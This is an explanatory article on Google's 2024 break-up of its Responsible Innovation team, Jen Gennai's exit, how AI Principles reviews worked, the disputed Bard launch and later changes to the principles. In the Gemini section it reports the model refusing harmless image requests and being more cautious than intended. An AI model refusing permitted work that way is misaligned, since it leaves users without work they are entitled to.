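# Google's 2024 reorganisation of its Responsible Innovation team and the departure of Jen Gennai

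## What was the Responsible Innovation team, and how did it review AI projects?

Google's Responsible Innovation team (RESIN) reviewed the company's AI projects against its published rules for AI. In January 2024 Google split up the team, and its founder, Jen Gennai, left her post as director. About 90% of the staff moved to Trust and Safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*.

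RESIN then had about 30 members and was a little over five years old. Its job was to apply the AI Principles, a set of rules that Google issued in June 2018 after months of staff protest. Most of the public detail about the split comes from one WIRED article, but Google wrote a good deal about the team's earlier work.

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google had developed AI to analyse military drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. In April 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and some resigned the following month, according to Kelleher (2018) in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. The protest letter drew more than 4,000 signatures, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Google announced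 that it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June Pichai published the AI Principles.

The principles set seven aims. AI at Google should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards and go to uses that fit the principles. They also named four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause, or are likely to cause, overall harm
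- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Despite its ban on harmful technology, Google could go ahead with a project that posed a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The ban on surveillance depended on "norms" that differ from country to country. It became RESIN's job to make these judgements project by project. Google could still take military contracts. In a post quoted in *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*, Pichai wrote that the company would keep working with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

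Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) dates the start of work on an ethical charter to 2017, before the petition, so the protests explain the timing of the principles better than their origin. According to Gennai's Google staff biography, *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, she co-wrote the principles with a group of experts in 2017 and set up RESIN in 2018. She came from Trust and Safety, where she had led user research and founded a team on ethical machine learning, and she had worked on algorithmic fairness since 2014, according to a Stanford Law School conference biography. The 2024 split moved most of her team to Trust and Safety.

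RESIN began with half a dozen full-time employees. It drew on user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, privacy advisers and lawyers, some of them part-time. By December 2018 Google reported more than 100 reviews, and it promised an external advisory group to complement the internal ones. Google dissolved that external group in 2019 after about ten days, as TechRadar's *Google dissolves AI ethics council* reported. Reviews stayed internal, though reviewers could still consult outsiders on particular cases.

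### How a review worked

The shortest outline of the procedure is Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page guide with four stages: intake, analysis, adjustment and decision.

According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), any employee could request a review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea. Reviewers also went through the pipeline of upcoming projects, including research and customer deals, and picked out those risky enough to need a formal review. They then identified which of the AI Principles applied.

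In the analysis, reviewers weighed the scale and scope of the likely benefits and harms and looked for precedents in earlier cases. Colleagues who specialised in privacy, security or fairness advised them. The harms ranged from unfair bias and stereotypes to misinformation and poor products. From 2022, reviewers had a more formal method. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) defined risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers estimated the "inherent" risk, before any safeguards, and then looked for measures to reduce it. They also had to consider the harm of not launching. For instance, a tool that helps doctors diagnose disease may raise concerns about fairness or privacy, but patients lose its benefits if Google withholds it.

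In the next stage, adjustment, the project team ran technical tests, such as checks for bias in a model, and changed its plans on the reviewers' advice. For a tool that recognised celebrities' faces in video, Google also commissioned a human rights assessment from an outside nonprofit, Business for Social Responsibility. The assessors warned that customers could use the tool for surveillance, and Google restricted it to vetted media companies, barred them from adding faces to it, and let celebrities opt out.

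At the end of a review, RESIN could approve a project, approve it with recommendations, or ask for a broader rework. Most projects passed on condition that their teams followed the reviewers' suggestions. If a hard question could affect several products, the case went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives who could order large changes or stop the project. The council's ruling could then serve as a precedent.

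It is less clear how much RESIN could block on its own authority. Google's *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020), a slide deck for a Japanese ministry, says the central review team had the final decision in any case that did not go to the executives. Two years later, Google wrote only that reviewers "provide launch guidance". Some of the best-documented refusals, on facial recognition and voice synthesis, went through the executives. So did Bard, Google's first public chatbot of the ChatGPT era. Gennai said a group of senior leaders approved its disputed launch in March 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a syndicated Bloomberg report.

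### Projects that reviewers held back or changed

An early review covered a Google research group's paper on a text-to-speech system that could learn a new voice from little data. Google explained in its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) that such a system could help people who had lost their voices, but impostors could also use it to deceive someone or get past a voice-activated lock. The paper passed review because the method needed better recordings than anyone could get from the internet, and listeners could still tell the copy from the speaker. Google still withheld the code and models, and in 2020 it made this a company-wide policy on the advice of senior technical and business staff. Its products could use synthetic voices with the user's consent and with privacy and security measures on the device, but Google would not open-source the models because someone might use them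 to make deepfakes.

In 2022, Google set stricter limits on Imagen and Parti, two systems that generate pictures from written descriptions. Reviewers saw that users could make deepfakes, pornography, violent scenes and harmful stereotypes if the systems drew people freely, so Google blocked all pictures of people in early testing, even for its own staff. This disappointed the testers, especially since other companies' models had no such block. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that an existing face classifier worked well on them, so they could filter out photorealistic faces and allow other pictures of people. This reduced the risk of deepfakes, but Imagen still tended to show people with lighter skin and depicted professions according to Western gender stereotypes. Google decided not to release it to the public without further safeguards.

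Google did not say who made that decision, so it is safer to credit the review process than RESIN alone. The hold did not last long. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reported that some cloud customers already had Imagen, with a digital watermark for its pictures. Google had weighed the danger of deepfakes against the value of realistic pictures of people to small businesses and creators, and had decided on a release with strict testing and filters.

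Reviewers approved Universal Dubbing, a service that uses generative AI to match a speaker's lips to a dubbed soundtrack, for research and education only. They weighed the risk that the technology could produce convincing deepfakes against research with the University of Arizona, which found that realistic dubbed video helped non-native English speakers learn a language faster. As Google expanded the service, it gave access only to authorised partners.

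Google tested for situations in which people might mistake Bard for a person, and then limited the chatbot's use of personal pronouns for itself and its claims to be human. The company presented this as an example of good practice drawn from hundreds of reviews, but did not say that RESIN had required it.

### How many reviews, and for whom?

Google counted more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2022. Most were about using generative models in products, services and features. For a staff of about 30, that is roughly 17 reviews per person, or one every three weeks.

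That average is only a rough guide to RESIN's workload. Google wrote that "we" had doubled the reviews but did not credit RESIN with all of them, and other parts of the company had their own reviewers. A single project could also go through several reviews. LaMDA, an earlier conversational model, had gone through eleven by late 2022.

Sources conflict on whether review was mandatory. WIRED reported that it was optional for most teams, and two employees had told Bloomberg much the same in April 2023. Insurance Journal reported that ethics reviews of products were "almost entirely voluntary", except for research papers and Google Cloud's own process. It also reported that AI research on topics such as biometrics or children had to pass a "sensitive topics" review by Gennai's team. However, Google wrote in its 2023 update that it conducted reviews for all generative AI projects.

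Both accounts can be true. RESIN's procedure relied heavily on teams coming forward, and in 2021 Google still only "encouraged" employees to use it. Even a sensitive project could miss it. Business Insider reported in 2018 that Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, had not gone through the new process. But in 2021 the executive council also ruled that no large language model should launch without a full AI Principles review, as Google disclosed that year. Teams launching these models therefore needed a review that ordinary product teams could skip. During 2023 Google added generative AI to many products, which would have brought many more teams under the stricter rule.

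A second possibility is that "review" had come to mean something lighter. Google was folding its AI checks into its general system for managing business risks, which handled what the company called "first-line reviews". A generative product might therefore have counted as reviewed even if nobody in RESIN had looked at it closely. Google has not published a breakdown that would settle this, and its claim to have covered every generative project rests on its own word.

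### The move into compliance, and the other reviewers

In 2022 Google expanded RESIN and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity. The office was part of Global Affairs, which handled legal, policy and government matters. Google called the move a milestone and said its purpose was "more centralized governance across all Google product areas." According to WIRED, some team members feared that a compliance office would put protecting Google ahead of protecting its users.

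Google's account of the new risk method slightly supports the fear. The company borrowed from its compliance and risk-management offices in designing the method, and aligned it with coming regulation in the United States and Europe. A year later it was checking early product designs against legal requirements, draft legislation and industry standards as well as the AI Principles. Still, Google told reviewers using the 2022 method to give priority to a product's effects on people and their surroundings, and much of the law on AI exists to protect users. The documents don't show whether legal compliance or the effects on people took priority when the two conflicted.

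RESIN was one of several groups that reviewed AI at Google. Google Cloud had one committee for its products and another for custom deals, on which four senior executives all had to agree. Cloud's reviewers worried that using AI to judge creditworthiness would disadvantage people by race or gender, and their decisions led Cloud to pause custom work in this area. The hardware division had its own review body, a Health Ethics Committee reviewed medical projects from 2020, and a Privacy Advisory Council checked all projects for privacy problems. As the central team, RESIN gave guidance to the product areas and kept the library of past cases. It was separate from the Ethical AI team, the research group that Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led until their contested departures in December 2020 and February 2021.

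Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind and Google Brain, had its own review group, the Responsibility and Safety Council. The council reviewed Gemini, the family of models that Google began putting into its products in December 2023. Google's most important new models therefore already had reviewers outside the Responsible Innovation team before the company split that team up.

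## What changed in January 2024, and how did Google explain it?

In January 2024, Paresh Dave reported in WIRED ("Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog") that RESIN had lost its leader and that Google had divided its staff between two departments. Dave's sources were four people who knew about the changes and spoke anonymously, and a Google spokesperson, Brian Gabriel. King, a cybersecurity executive, wrote in *Google Restructures Its Principal AI Ethics Group*, a retelling of Dave's article, that Pichai had recently written to employees about the company's priorities for 2024 and stressed responsible AI development.

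### What Google confirmed and what unnamed sources said

Gabriel confirmed the split itself and its proportions. Most of the rest came from the four unnamed people.

| Reported fact | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|
| 90% of the staff moved to Trust and Safety and 10% stayed | Google, through Gabriel |
| The team's work would continue in a stronger form | Google, through Gabriel |
| The team had about 30 people | Unnamed sources |
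| Gennai left the director's post in January | Unnamed sources |
| Gennai became an adviser at Google | Her LinkedIn profile |
| Gennai would soon leave Google | An inference by unnamed sources |
| There were apparently no layoffs | Unnamed sources |
| Staff did not know how AI Principles reviews would continue | Unnamed sources |

If the team had 30 members, about three stayed in the Office of Compliance and Integrity and about 27 moved. These figures are estimates because they combine Google's percentages with the sources' headcount, and both look rounded.

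Trust and Safety and the compliance office both belonged to Global Affairs, so the reviewers changed departments but stayed in the same division. HyScaler's *Discover Google AI Ethics Team Crumbles As Leader Departs And Faces Restructuring*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, incorrectly presents the change as a move into Global Affairs. It describes employees as worried that RESIN's work would come under that division and its head, Kent Walker, although it says earlier that RESIN was already there.

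The other accounts of the split repeat WIRED. Neither King nor HyScaler interviewed anyone, Digital Watch published only a summary, and We Count's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, an entry in a Canadian research centre's library, credits WIRED. No independent report has surfaced from CNBC or any other outlet. These accounts therefore add no evidence, and they lose some of WIRED's caution. For example, HyScaler dropped the qualification that there were "apparently" no layoffs, though King kept it.

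### Did Google disband the team?

Google split up RESIN but did not disband it, if disbanding means closing the team and scattering or dismissing its members. Nine-tenths of the staff went to the same department, and Gabriel spoke of moving "this particular Responsible AI team". But the team lost its director, a few members did not move with the others, and Google did not disclose whether those who moved kept working as one unit.

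Some evidence suggests that central reviews continued. In March 2022, Reena Jana signed *Lift as you lead* as head of content and partnerships in Responsible Innovation. Her speaker profile for the 2024 SXSW festival, *Reena Jana*, lists her as head of AI transparency in Trust and Safety and as a member of Google's "central AI Principles review body". So at least one person from the old team had a post in Trust and Safety and still described herself as a reviewer. But participants write these profiles themselves, and Jana may have kept a line from an older version.

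### Where Gennai and Tangdall went

Gennai stepped down as director in January 2024 but did not leave Google immediately. Her LinkedIn profile listed her as an AI ethics and compliance adviser at the company. WIRED's sources took the new title as a sign that she would soon leave, and she later did.

The date of Gennai's departure is not public. The earliest dated sign of her next job is Leading Transformational Change's *Jen Gennai* (2025), a podcast episode from 9 April 2025 that links to the website of T3, a consultancy, so she probably left Google in the 15 months after the split. Compliance Week's undated article *Boards eager for AI adoption, but governance lags* describes her as a former Google leader who is now partner and head of responsible AI and AI risk management at T3. Sessionize's speaker profile *Jen Gennai* gives a similar title.

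According to its Clutch listing, T3 is a London firm, founded in 2023, that advises banks, insurers, asset managers and technology companies on AI safety and assurance. Gennai also trains business leaders. An episode of the podcast Product Rising, apparently from 2026, introduced her as a consultant who helps leaders adopt AI without eroding their staff's abilities.

Neither Gennai nor Google gave a reason for her leaving the director's post, and she did not comment on the WIRED report.

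RESIN also lost Sara Tangdall, its lead ethics specialist for the AI Principles, who became responsible AI product director at Salesforce, a business software company. Her Digital Summit biography, *Sara Tangdall*, confirms the new job. She had spent five years at Google and was a founding member of RESIN. She reviewed hundreds of products there, including several of Google's main generative AI launches, for problems such as bias, false answers and toxic content. At Salesforce she again reviews generative AI before launch. There is no evidence that the split caused her exit, though King presents it as part of the restructuring. She may have accepted the Salesforce job before she knew of Google's plans.

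### Gabriel's explanation

Gabriel presented the split as a sign of Google's commitment to responsible AI. He told WIRED that it had brought the team "to the center of our well-established trust and safety efforts", which were already part of Google's product reviews and plans. He added that the move would "help us strengthen and scale our responsible innovation work across the company."

There is a reasonable argument for this. RESIN had depended heavily on product teams coming forward, and some never did. If Trust and Safety already helped review and plan products, reviewers there could reach a project without waiting for an invitation. They could also draw on a larger organisation as the number of AI products grew.

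Gabriel explained the team's new place in the company but declined to say how Google would review AI projects from then on. He did not say who would receive review requests, who would make the final decision, or whether hard cases would still go to the Advanced Technology Review Council, the group of executives who could stop a project. WIRED could not establish how the two parts of the team would divide the work.

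### Pichai's note of April 2024

A fuller explanation came three months later from Pichai, in *Building for our AI future*, a note to employees that Google also published. He announced several reorganisations at once, and two of them concerned responsible AI:

- Google had "recently moved other responsibility teams" into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing and evaluating AI.
- The responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, to be closer to the people building the models.

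Pichai did not name RESIN, but his first point almost certainly includes it, because the timing and destination match. He wrote of "teams", so Google may have moved others too.

He did not name the research teams either. They probably included the Center for Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, a technical research group under Marian Croak. Jana had described it in 2022 as the counterpart to Gennai's team, which handled operations and governance. The two groups then had more than 200 people combined. If RESIN was already close to its later size of 30, most of those people worked for Croak, and the April move affected far more staff than the January one.

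Pichai said the moves would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level" and strengthen the feedback loop between models, products and users. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, the fault may lie in the model, which many products share, or in how one product uses it. Specialists who work with the model's builders can change its training, while those who work on products can add a filter or a warning, so each group needs to know what the other has found.

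In the same note, Pichai announced that all of Google's large-scale model building was moving into Google DeepMind, which the responsible AI researchers were also joining. He also said Google was standardising launch requirements for AI features and spending more on "red team" testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

Pichai gave accountability as his reason for the responsible AI moves, but the note as a whole was about speed. He introduced the changes as a way to "simplify decisions and help us work better and faster", and Google's preface mentioned "velocity and execution". Accountability and speed are compatible, since a product team loses time when it doesn't know whose approval it needs. But Pichai did not explain what would happen when a reviewer wanted to slow a launch.

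Google repeated his explanation almost word for word the next month in *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), a report on its approach to AI. Laurie Richardson, the vice president for Trust and Safety, signed the foreword. The report clarifies the division of labour a little by explaining that Google assessed risks once for the model and again for each product built on it, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and risky in another. It also mentions a new team that looked for unexpected failures in generative AI products.

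### The earlier plan to spread reviews across the company

Google had announced part of this change before WIRED reported the split. In its progress report for 2023, Google said it was bringing its AI reviews into a company-wide "enterprise risk management" system and working to "integrate and expand" its AI Principles work across different functions.

The report gives two main reasons. The volume of reviews grew as Google added AI to all its products, and Google expected the risk system to help it meet new demands from the White House's executive order on AI, the G7's guidelines for AI developers and the EU's AI Act.

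Google was also preparing product teams to do more of the work themselves. In 2023 it gave them self-service guides to common generative AI risks and the usual remedies. It opened online "boot camps" to all employees, where they could practise on mock ethics reviews. About 1,800 people completed a new course on building AI products responsibly.

Gabriel's statement, Pichai's note and the 2023 plan all suggest that Google wanted to review more AI while relying less on one small central team. The 2023 plan started from risk management and the law, whereas Pichai started from how Google builds AI, and placed specialists close to model development and in Trust and Safety. His note does not mention enterprise risk management, and the passages of the 2023 report that set out the plan do not mention Trust and Safety. The plan therefore helps to explain why Google relied less on the central team,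 but not why it chose Trust and Safety.

Part of the reason may be that generative AI had made the two jobs more alike. Google's 2023 rules for what its models must not produce cover child abuse material, hate speech, harassment, instructions for dangerous activities, spam and phishing. An organisation that fights abuse of Google's services would already be familiar with most of these problems. Google wrote in 2024 that its rules for generative AI built on its earlier experience keeping users safe on its platforms. RESIN had also handled questions that have less in common with policing abuse, such as whether to offer a tool that recognises celebrities at all.

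The plan and the split could also be parts of one design. In corporate risk management, the "first line" usually means the business teams that create a risk and check it themselves, while a smaller "second line" in compliance sets standards and oversees them. Google used the term "first-line reviews" for its AI checks without defining it. The three or so people who stayed in the Office of Compliance and Integrity may have been a second line, but this is a guess because Google did not describe their job.

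## Did the change weaken ethics oversight?

Critics had good reasons to worry about the split, but nobody has shown that it weakened Google's reviews. The most serious reported clash between RESIN's reviewers and their managers, over the launch of Bard, came ten months before the split. Whether the split weakened oversight therefore depends largely on how independent the team still was when it happened.

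### What employees and outside critics objected to

The best-supported objection concerns AI Principles reviews. WIRED's unnamed sources said staff did not know how the reviews would continue, and Google declined to explain. Digital Watch wrote that the changes had left employees questioning whether Google could still develop AI responsibly. This confusion in the first weeks of the reorganisation does not prove that reviews stopped or became weaker, because a department may take over a process before writing new instructions.

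Digital Watch said the lack of detail raised doubts about Google's dedication to its principles, but that the move also appeared to signal a commitment to responsible AI. BTW Media, a technology news site, called RESIN's future uncertain without Gennai and noted that Google often reorganises its teams but had left this one mostly alone. Hundreds of other employees worked on AI oversight, but RESIN was the most prominent group, and its remit covered all of Google's core services.

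That prominence is the basis for the objection that the work lost visibility. Before the split, an employee with doubts about a product could go to a team known for this one job. Afterwards, most of the same reviewers belonged to a department with many other duties. The drawback is plausible, but BTW Media did not attribute the objection to any employee, and the loss of visibility would be hard to measure.

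More people described growing commercial pressure, but before the split. In April 2023 Bloomberg published a report, later republished by Insurance Journal, based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red", an internal emergency, and rushed to put generative AI into the main products. The workers said managers told safety and ethics staff not to obstruct the new tools or try to stop them. Google also laid off at least three responsible AI staff in January 2023, including the head of governance and programmes.

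Two well-known critics commented in the same report, though neither was talking about the 2024 split. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager who runs the Signal Foundation, said AI ethics had "taken a back seat" and would not work unless it came before profit and growth. Margaret Mitchell, the former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, thought people who felt so unsupported would probably do less good work.

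Some of this criticism was also about a different team, the research organisation under Marian Croak. This was the ethics group that Google had promised to enlarge, and Bloomberg described it as "disempowered and demoralized". Former members had complained in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) that new money and a new structure would not change who held power. RESIN worked under the same company leadership, so the complaint is relevant, but it is not direct evidence about Gennai's reviewers.

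Some Google employees disagreed with the critics, telling Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on Google's chatbots, saw some benefit in the code red. Another former employee said that before the code red, engineers could find it hard even to get access to the company's most advanced models.

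### The dispute over Bard

In December 2022 Gennai called a meeting of her team and suggested that faster launches might require compromises. Google scored products' readiness for release in several categories. Insurance Journal reported that engineers still had to reach 100% in some, such as child safety. Gennai thought "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

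Google then asked employees to test Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee posted a plea to Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the post, and many agreed with it.

The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two of RESIN's reviewers had advised in March against launching Bard. According to the newspaper's sources, Gennai removed their recommendation from the risk evaluation and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that she had overruled an evaluation by members of her team that found Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards.

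Gennai disputed this account, telling both The New York Times and Bloomberg that she had added potential risks to the reviewers' evaluation. She told the Times that Bard was an experiment, so its reviewers were not supposed to rule on whether it should launch. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone and that she had passed the expanded analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. She said the group "determined it was appropriate to move forward" with a limited experimental launch, on condition that Google continued the model's pre-training, strengthened its safeguards and added suitable disclaimers.

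According to both accounts, Gennai changed the evaluation before senior leaders acted on it. The dispute is about whether her changes made Bard look safer. She could have both added new risks and removed the recommendation, and her argument about experiments would explain why she thought the recommendation did not belong. The claim that she played down the risks' severity is harder to judge because neither version of the evaluation is public.

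Even if Gennai's account is entirely accurate, her reviewers had little power over this launch. They could list the risks of an experiment but could not advise against releasing it, and the people who decided included product and business leaders. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive flaws in a product labelled an experiment. If the label also stopped reviewers from making a recommendation, Google could limit a review by calling the product an experiment.

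This limit is hard to reconcile with the 2021 ruling by Google's executive council that every large language model needed a full AI Principles review before launch. The two are consistent only if reviewers could complete a full review without making a recommendation.

The dispute weakens the claim that Google lost an independent watchdog in January 2024. RESIN's director could change her reviewers' findings, and executives could launch a product despite them. But by her own account, she also gave those executives a longer list of risks. It is unclear who would present risks to executives for the reviewers who moved to Trust and Safety.

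### A former employee's account

In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, published in 2024 after Gemini's image failures, an anonymous former employee described the reviews more harshly. The source repeated the claims that reviewers had found Bard unsafe and that Gennai had edited their responses, and crudely rejected her defence that Bard was only a preview product. This may not be independent confirmation, since the same person could have spoken to The New York Times or Bloomberg the year before.

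According to the account, employees submitted cases for review through "Case Assessment and Operation Sync", or CHAOS, a Google form rather than a proper ticketing system. Each case was then assigned to a reviewer, who had no deadline unless the submission mentioned an upcoming launch. The system also sent no alerts, so a case could wait a long time while its reviewer was out of the office. Many reviewers had no background in AI or technology, and heads of department could change who carried out a review.

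Some of these complaints are stronger than others. A missing deadline or alert is clearly an administrative fault. A reviewer without technical training may still be the right person to judge a human rights problem, and Google had deliberately mixed disciplines in its reviews. But that reviewer would struggle to check a claim about how a model works, and might have to trust the team that built it.

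The former employee also said that reviewers had shifted from considering how a model might affect users to considering the business risk to Google. Some of RESIN's members had feared something similar when the team joined the compliance office in 2022.

It is unclear when this change happened. Fox Business placed it after the compliance office and Trust and Safety had "absorbed" the team, but those two moves were more than a year apart. If the change came after the 2022 move but before the 2024 one, the split did not cause it, whereas if it followed the 2024 move, it would be the most direct evidence yet that the split weakened oversight. Google instructed reviewers in its written 2022 method to put effects on people first, so if the change happened that year, it went against the company's own instructions.

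Google rejected the account as "old claims that reflect a single former employee's view" and said it was an inaccurate picture of how the company launches AI products. The word "old" fits the earlier date better, but Google did not address the form, the deadlines or the change in the question. The details remain unproven because they rest on one anonymous source and Google has issued only a general denial.

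### The case for Trust and Safety

The former employee's account also supports part of Google's case for the move. Reviewers could ask a product team to run tests, but the team could refuse. The developers of generative AI did not have to work with the fairness specialists, because the two groups had different bosses. Advice that a team can avoid or refuse is a weak check, even when the adviser is independent. Trust and Safety already took part in product launches, as Gabriel pointed out, so its staff may have been harder to avoid. With more people, it could also spread routine cases among its reviewers and leave the specialists more time for hard ones.

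Another advantage is that Trust and Safety keeps working on a product after its release, while AI Principles reviewers mostly had to predict how people would use it. In its 2024 report on responsible AI, Google said it keeps attacking its own products in tests after launch and looks for problems in user feedback, bug reports and social media. It then builds the lessons into the protections for later products. Reviewers who see how people actually misuse one chatbot should be better at predicting how they will misuse the next.

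The work had roots in Trust and Safety, but RESIN had since drawn on experts in fields such as racial justice and gender equity, according to Gennai's Stanford Law School biography. Managers in a department that fights spam and scams could easily prioritise harms they can count and remove. A product that treats one group slightly worse than another may break no abuse rule, and its users may never notice.

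Reviewers can take part in the launch process without having the authority to delay a launch. The case for moving RESIN reviewers to Trust and Safety is strongest if that team could require changes to a product, but Google did not explain whether the former RESIN reviewers gained that power.

Employees were also finding it harder to object in other ways. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that new rules had restricted the mailing lists and internal channels where staff used to voice doubts. In the note explaining the responsible AI moves, Pichai told employees not to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics" at work, although he also praised Google's culture of open discussion. He was not writing about ethics reviews, but a company depends more on formal reviews to alert its leaders to problems when open protest is less welcome.

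### Research on ethics staff in technology companies

Other companies' experience gives some idea of how a reorganisation can affect this kind of work. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for 30 to 70 minutes each. Most worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, while four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

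The study has limits as evidence about Google. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The paper omits the companies' names, so readers cannot tell which interviewees, if any, worked at Google. One of the four authors, Andrew Smart, was a Google researcher. The study came out seven months before the split.

Ali and colleagues found that most product teams were friendly to ethics staff but put their launches first. Ethics staff usually had no authority to demand changes, so they depended on persuasion and personal contacts. One staff member avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help engineers "make a better product". Companies also rewarded staff for meeting numerical targets, but the benefits of ethics work were hard to quantify.

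Frequent reorganisations made ethics work harder. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not get access to knowledge that would have helped him avoid repeating old projects. The researchers added that a reorganisation could break up the relationships ethics staff relied on. The intern's case is the only detailed example in this short part of the paper, so it shows how the damage can happen but not how often.

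RESIN was vulnerable in the same way, because many of its cases came from product teams that chose to ask for advice and needed to know whom to ask. The team also kept a library of past decisions, which is most useful to people who remember the reasons behind them. Google limited the damage by moving nine-tenths of the staff to one department. But Gennai and Sara Tangdall, the lead ethics specialist, had been on the team from the beginning, and their successors could not quickly replace their memory and contacts.

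The study also contains some support for Google's side. A director at a large technology company, who had never consulted its fairness team, told the researchers that small teams could not keep auditing every product. He was defending the practice of leaving product teams to check their own work, and academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Still, his point about small teams would apply to a team of 30 at Google. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of the six had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

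A few interviewees worked at companies that required an assessment at the start of a project and committee approval for sensitive cases. They usually liked this system. Other interviewees complained that product teams often came to them just before launch, when a major change would cause delay and anger. This research suggests that the move to Trust and Safety would have helped if it made Google's reviews earlier and harder to skip.

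But the department's name alone would not be enough. One interviewee who did ethics work in a trust and safety team still had to find out who had influence in each product team and win them over. He had left an earlier employer because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches without the seniority or protection to do so safely.

### What evidence would settle the question?

Google could settle much of the argument by publishing records from before and after January 2024, especially those that show what happened when a reviewer objected to a launch.

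| Evidence | Sign of weaker oversight | Sign of stronger oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI launches that reviewers examined | It fell | It rose |
| Timing of reviews | Most came just before launch | Most came during design |
| Launches that reviewers stopped, delayed or changed | Fewer, among projects of similar risk | As many or more |
| Reviewers' recommendations | Managers could remove them | Executives saw the original text |
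| Power to escalate | Reviewers needed a manager's permission | Reviewers could go directly to executives |
| Access to developers | Reviewers saw only the finished product | Reviewers could test models during development |

Google planned a similar move in 2026, the transfer of a Google DeepMind responsibility team to Global Affairs. One of the main worries among the team's staff was that they would lose access to the developers of Gemini, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

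The number of reviews alone would not show whether oversight weakened. Google's total for 2023 did not indicate how many reviews ended in a refusal or a major change. The total could rise after the split because reviewers were reaching more products or because each review had become shorter. Google's May 2024 report does not give the number of reviews or blocked launches.

The number of blocked launches could also be misleading. It might fall because reviewers had lost the power to block launches, or because they had joined projects earlier and fixed problems in time. To tell which, an outsider would need a sample of cases showing the reviewers' original advice, any changes their managers made to it and the final decision. The same records for Bard would resolve most of the dispute over it.

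## What happened to Google's AI responsibility work afterwards?

Within weeks of the split, Google had to switch off an image feature that its reviewers might have been expected to question. Over the next two and a half years, it also cut some Trust and Safety jobs, removed the bans from its AI Principles and moved another responsibility team. No source shows that the split caused any of these events, though some involved the same department or the same kind of work.

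### Gemini's image failures and the Trust and Safety cuts

In February 2024, users found that Gemini generated historically inaccurate images of people of colour, such as showing them as German soldiers in the Second World War. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president then in charge of Search, gave two causes in a company post the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce players of only one ethnicity, but it had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

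The first fault overcorrected a known problem. In 2022, Google's reviewers had worried that its image model Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin. A modest set of historical prompts would probably have exposed the new error, so the failure looks like a gap in testing. Raghavan did not say whether the feature had gone through an AI Principles review. The feature had launched about three weeks before his post, so Google probably did much of the design work before the split.

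The former employee's account in Fox Business of poorly run reviews comes closest to linking the reorganisation to this feature, but it did not show that the reorganisation had let the feature through.

Pichai told employees that Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures and more testing. But on 1 March Bloomberg reported that Google had cut a small number of jobs in Trust and Safety, while others in the department worked around the clock on Gemini's problems. Bloomberg did not report that anyone from RESIN lost a job. The cuts fit poorly with Google's promise in January to strengthen its responsibility work, but they were too small to show that it was abandoning that work.

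### The AI Principles without their bans

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the AI Principles with a shorter text built around bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. The new version dropped the list of four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue, which included weapons, and surveillance that broke international norms.

James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, explained the change the same day in a Google post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) added that since 2018 AI had become a general-purpose technology and bodies such as the G7 had produced their own frameworks.

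Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google's Ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the change erased the work of many people at Google and meant the company would probably now work on technology that can kill. Human Rights Watch criticised Google for abandoning its self-imposed limits and said this showed why voluntary principles could not replace binding law. Google's reasons support working with governments on defence but do not explain why it also needed to drop the limits on surveillance.

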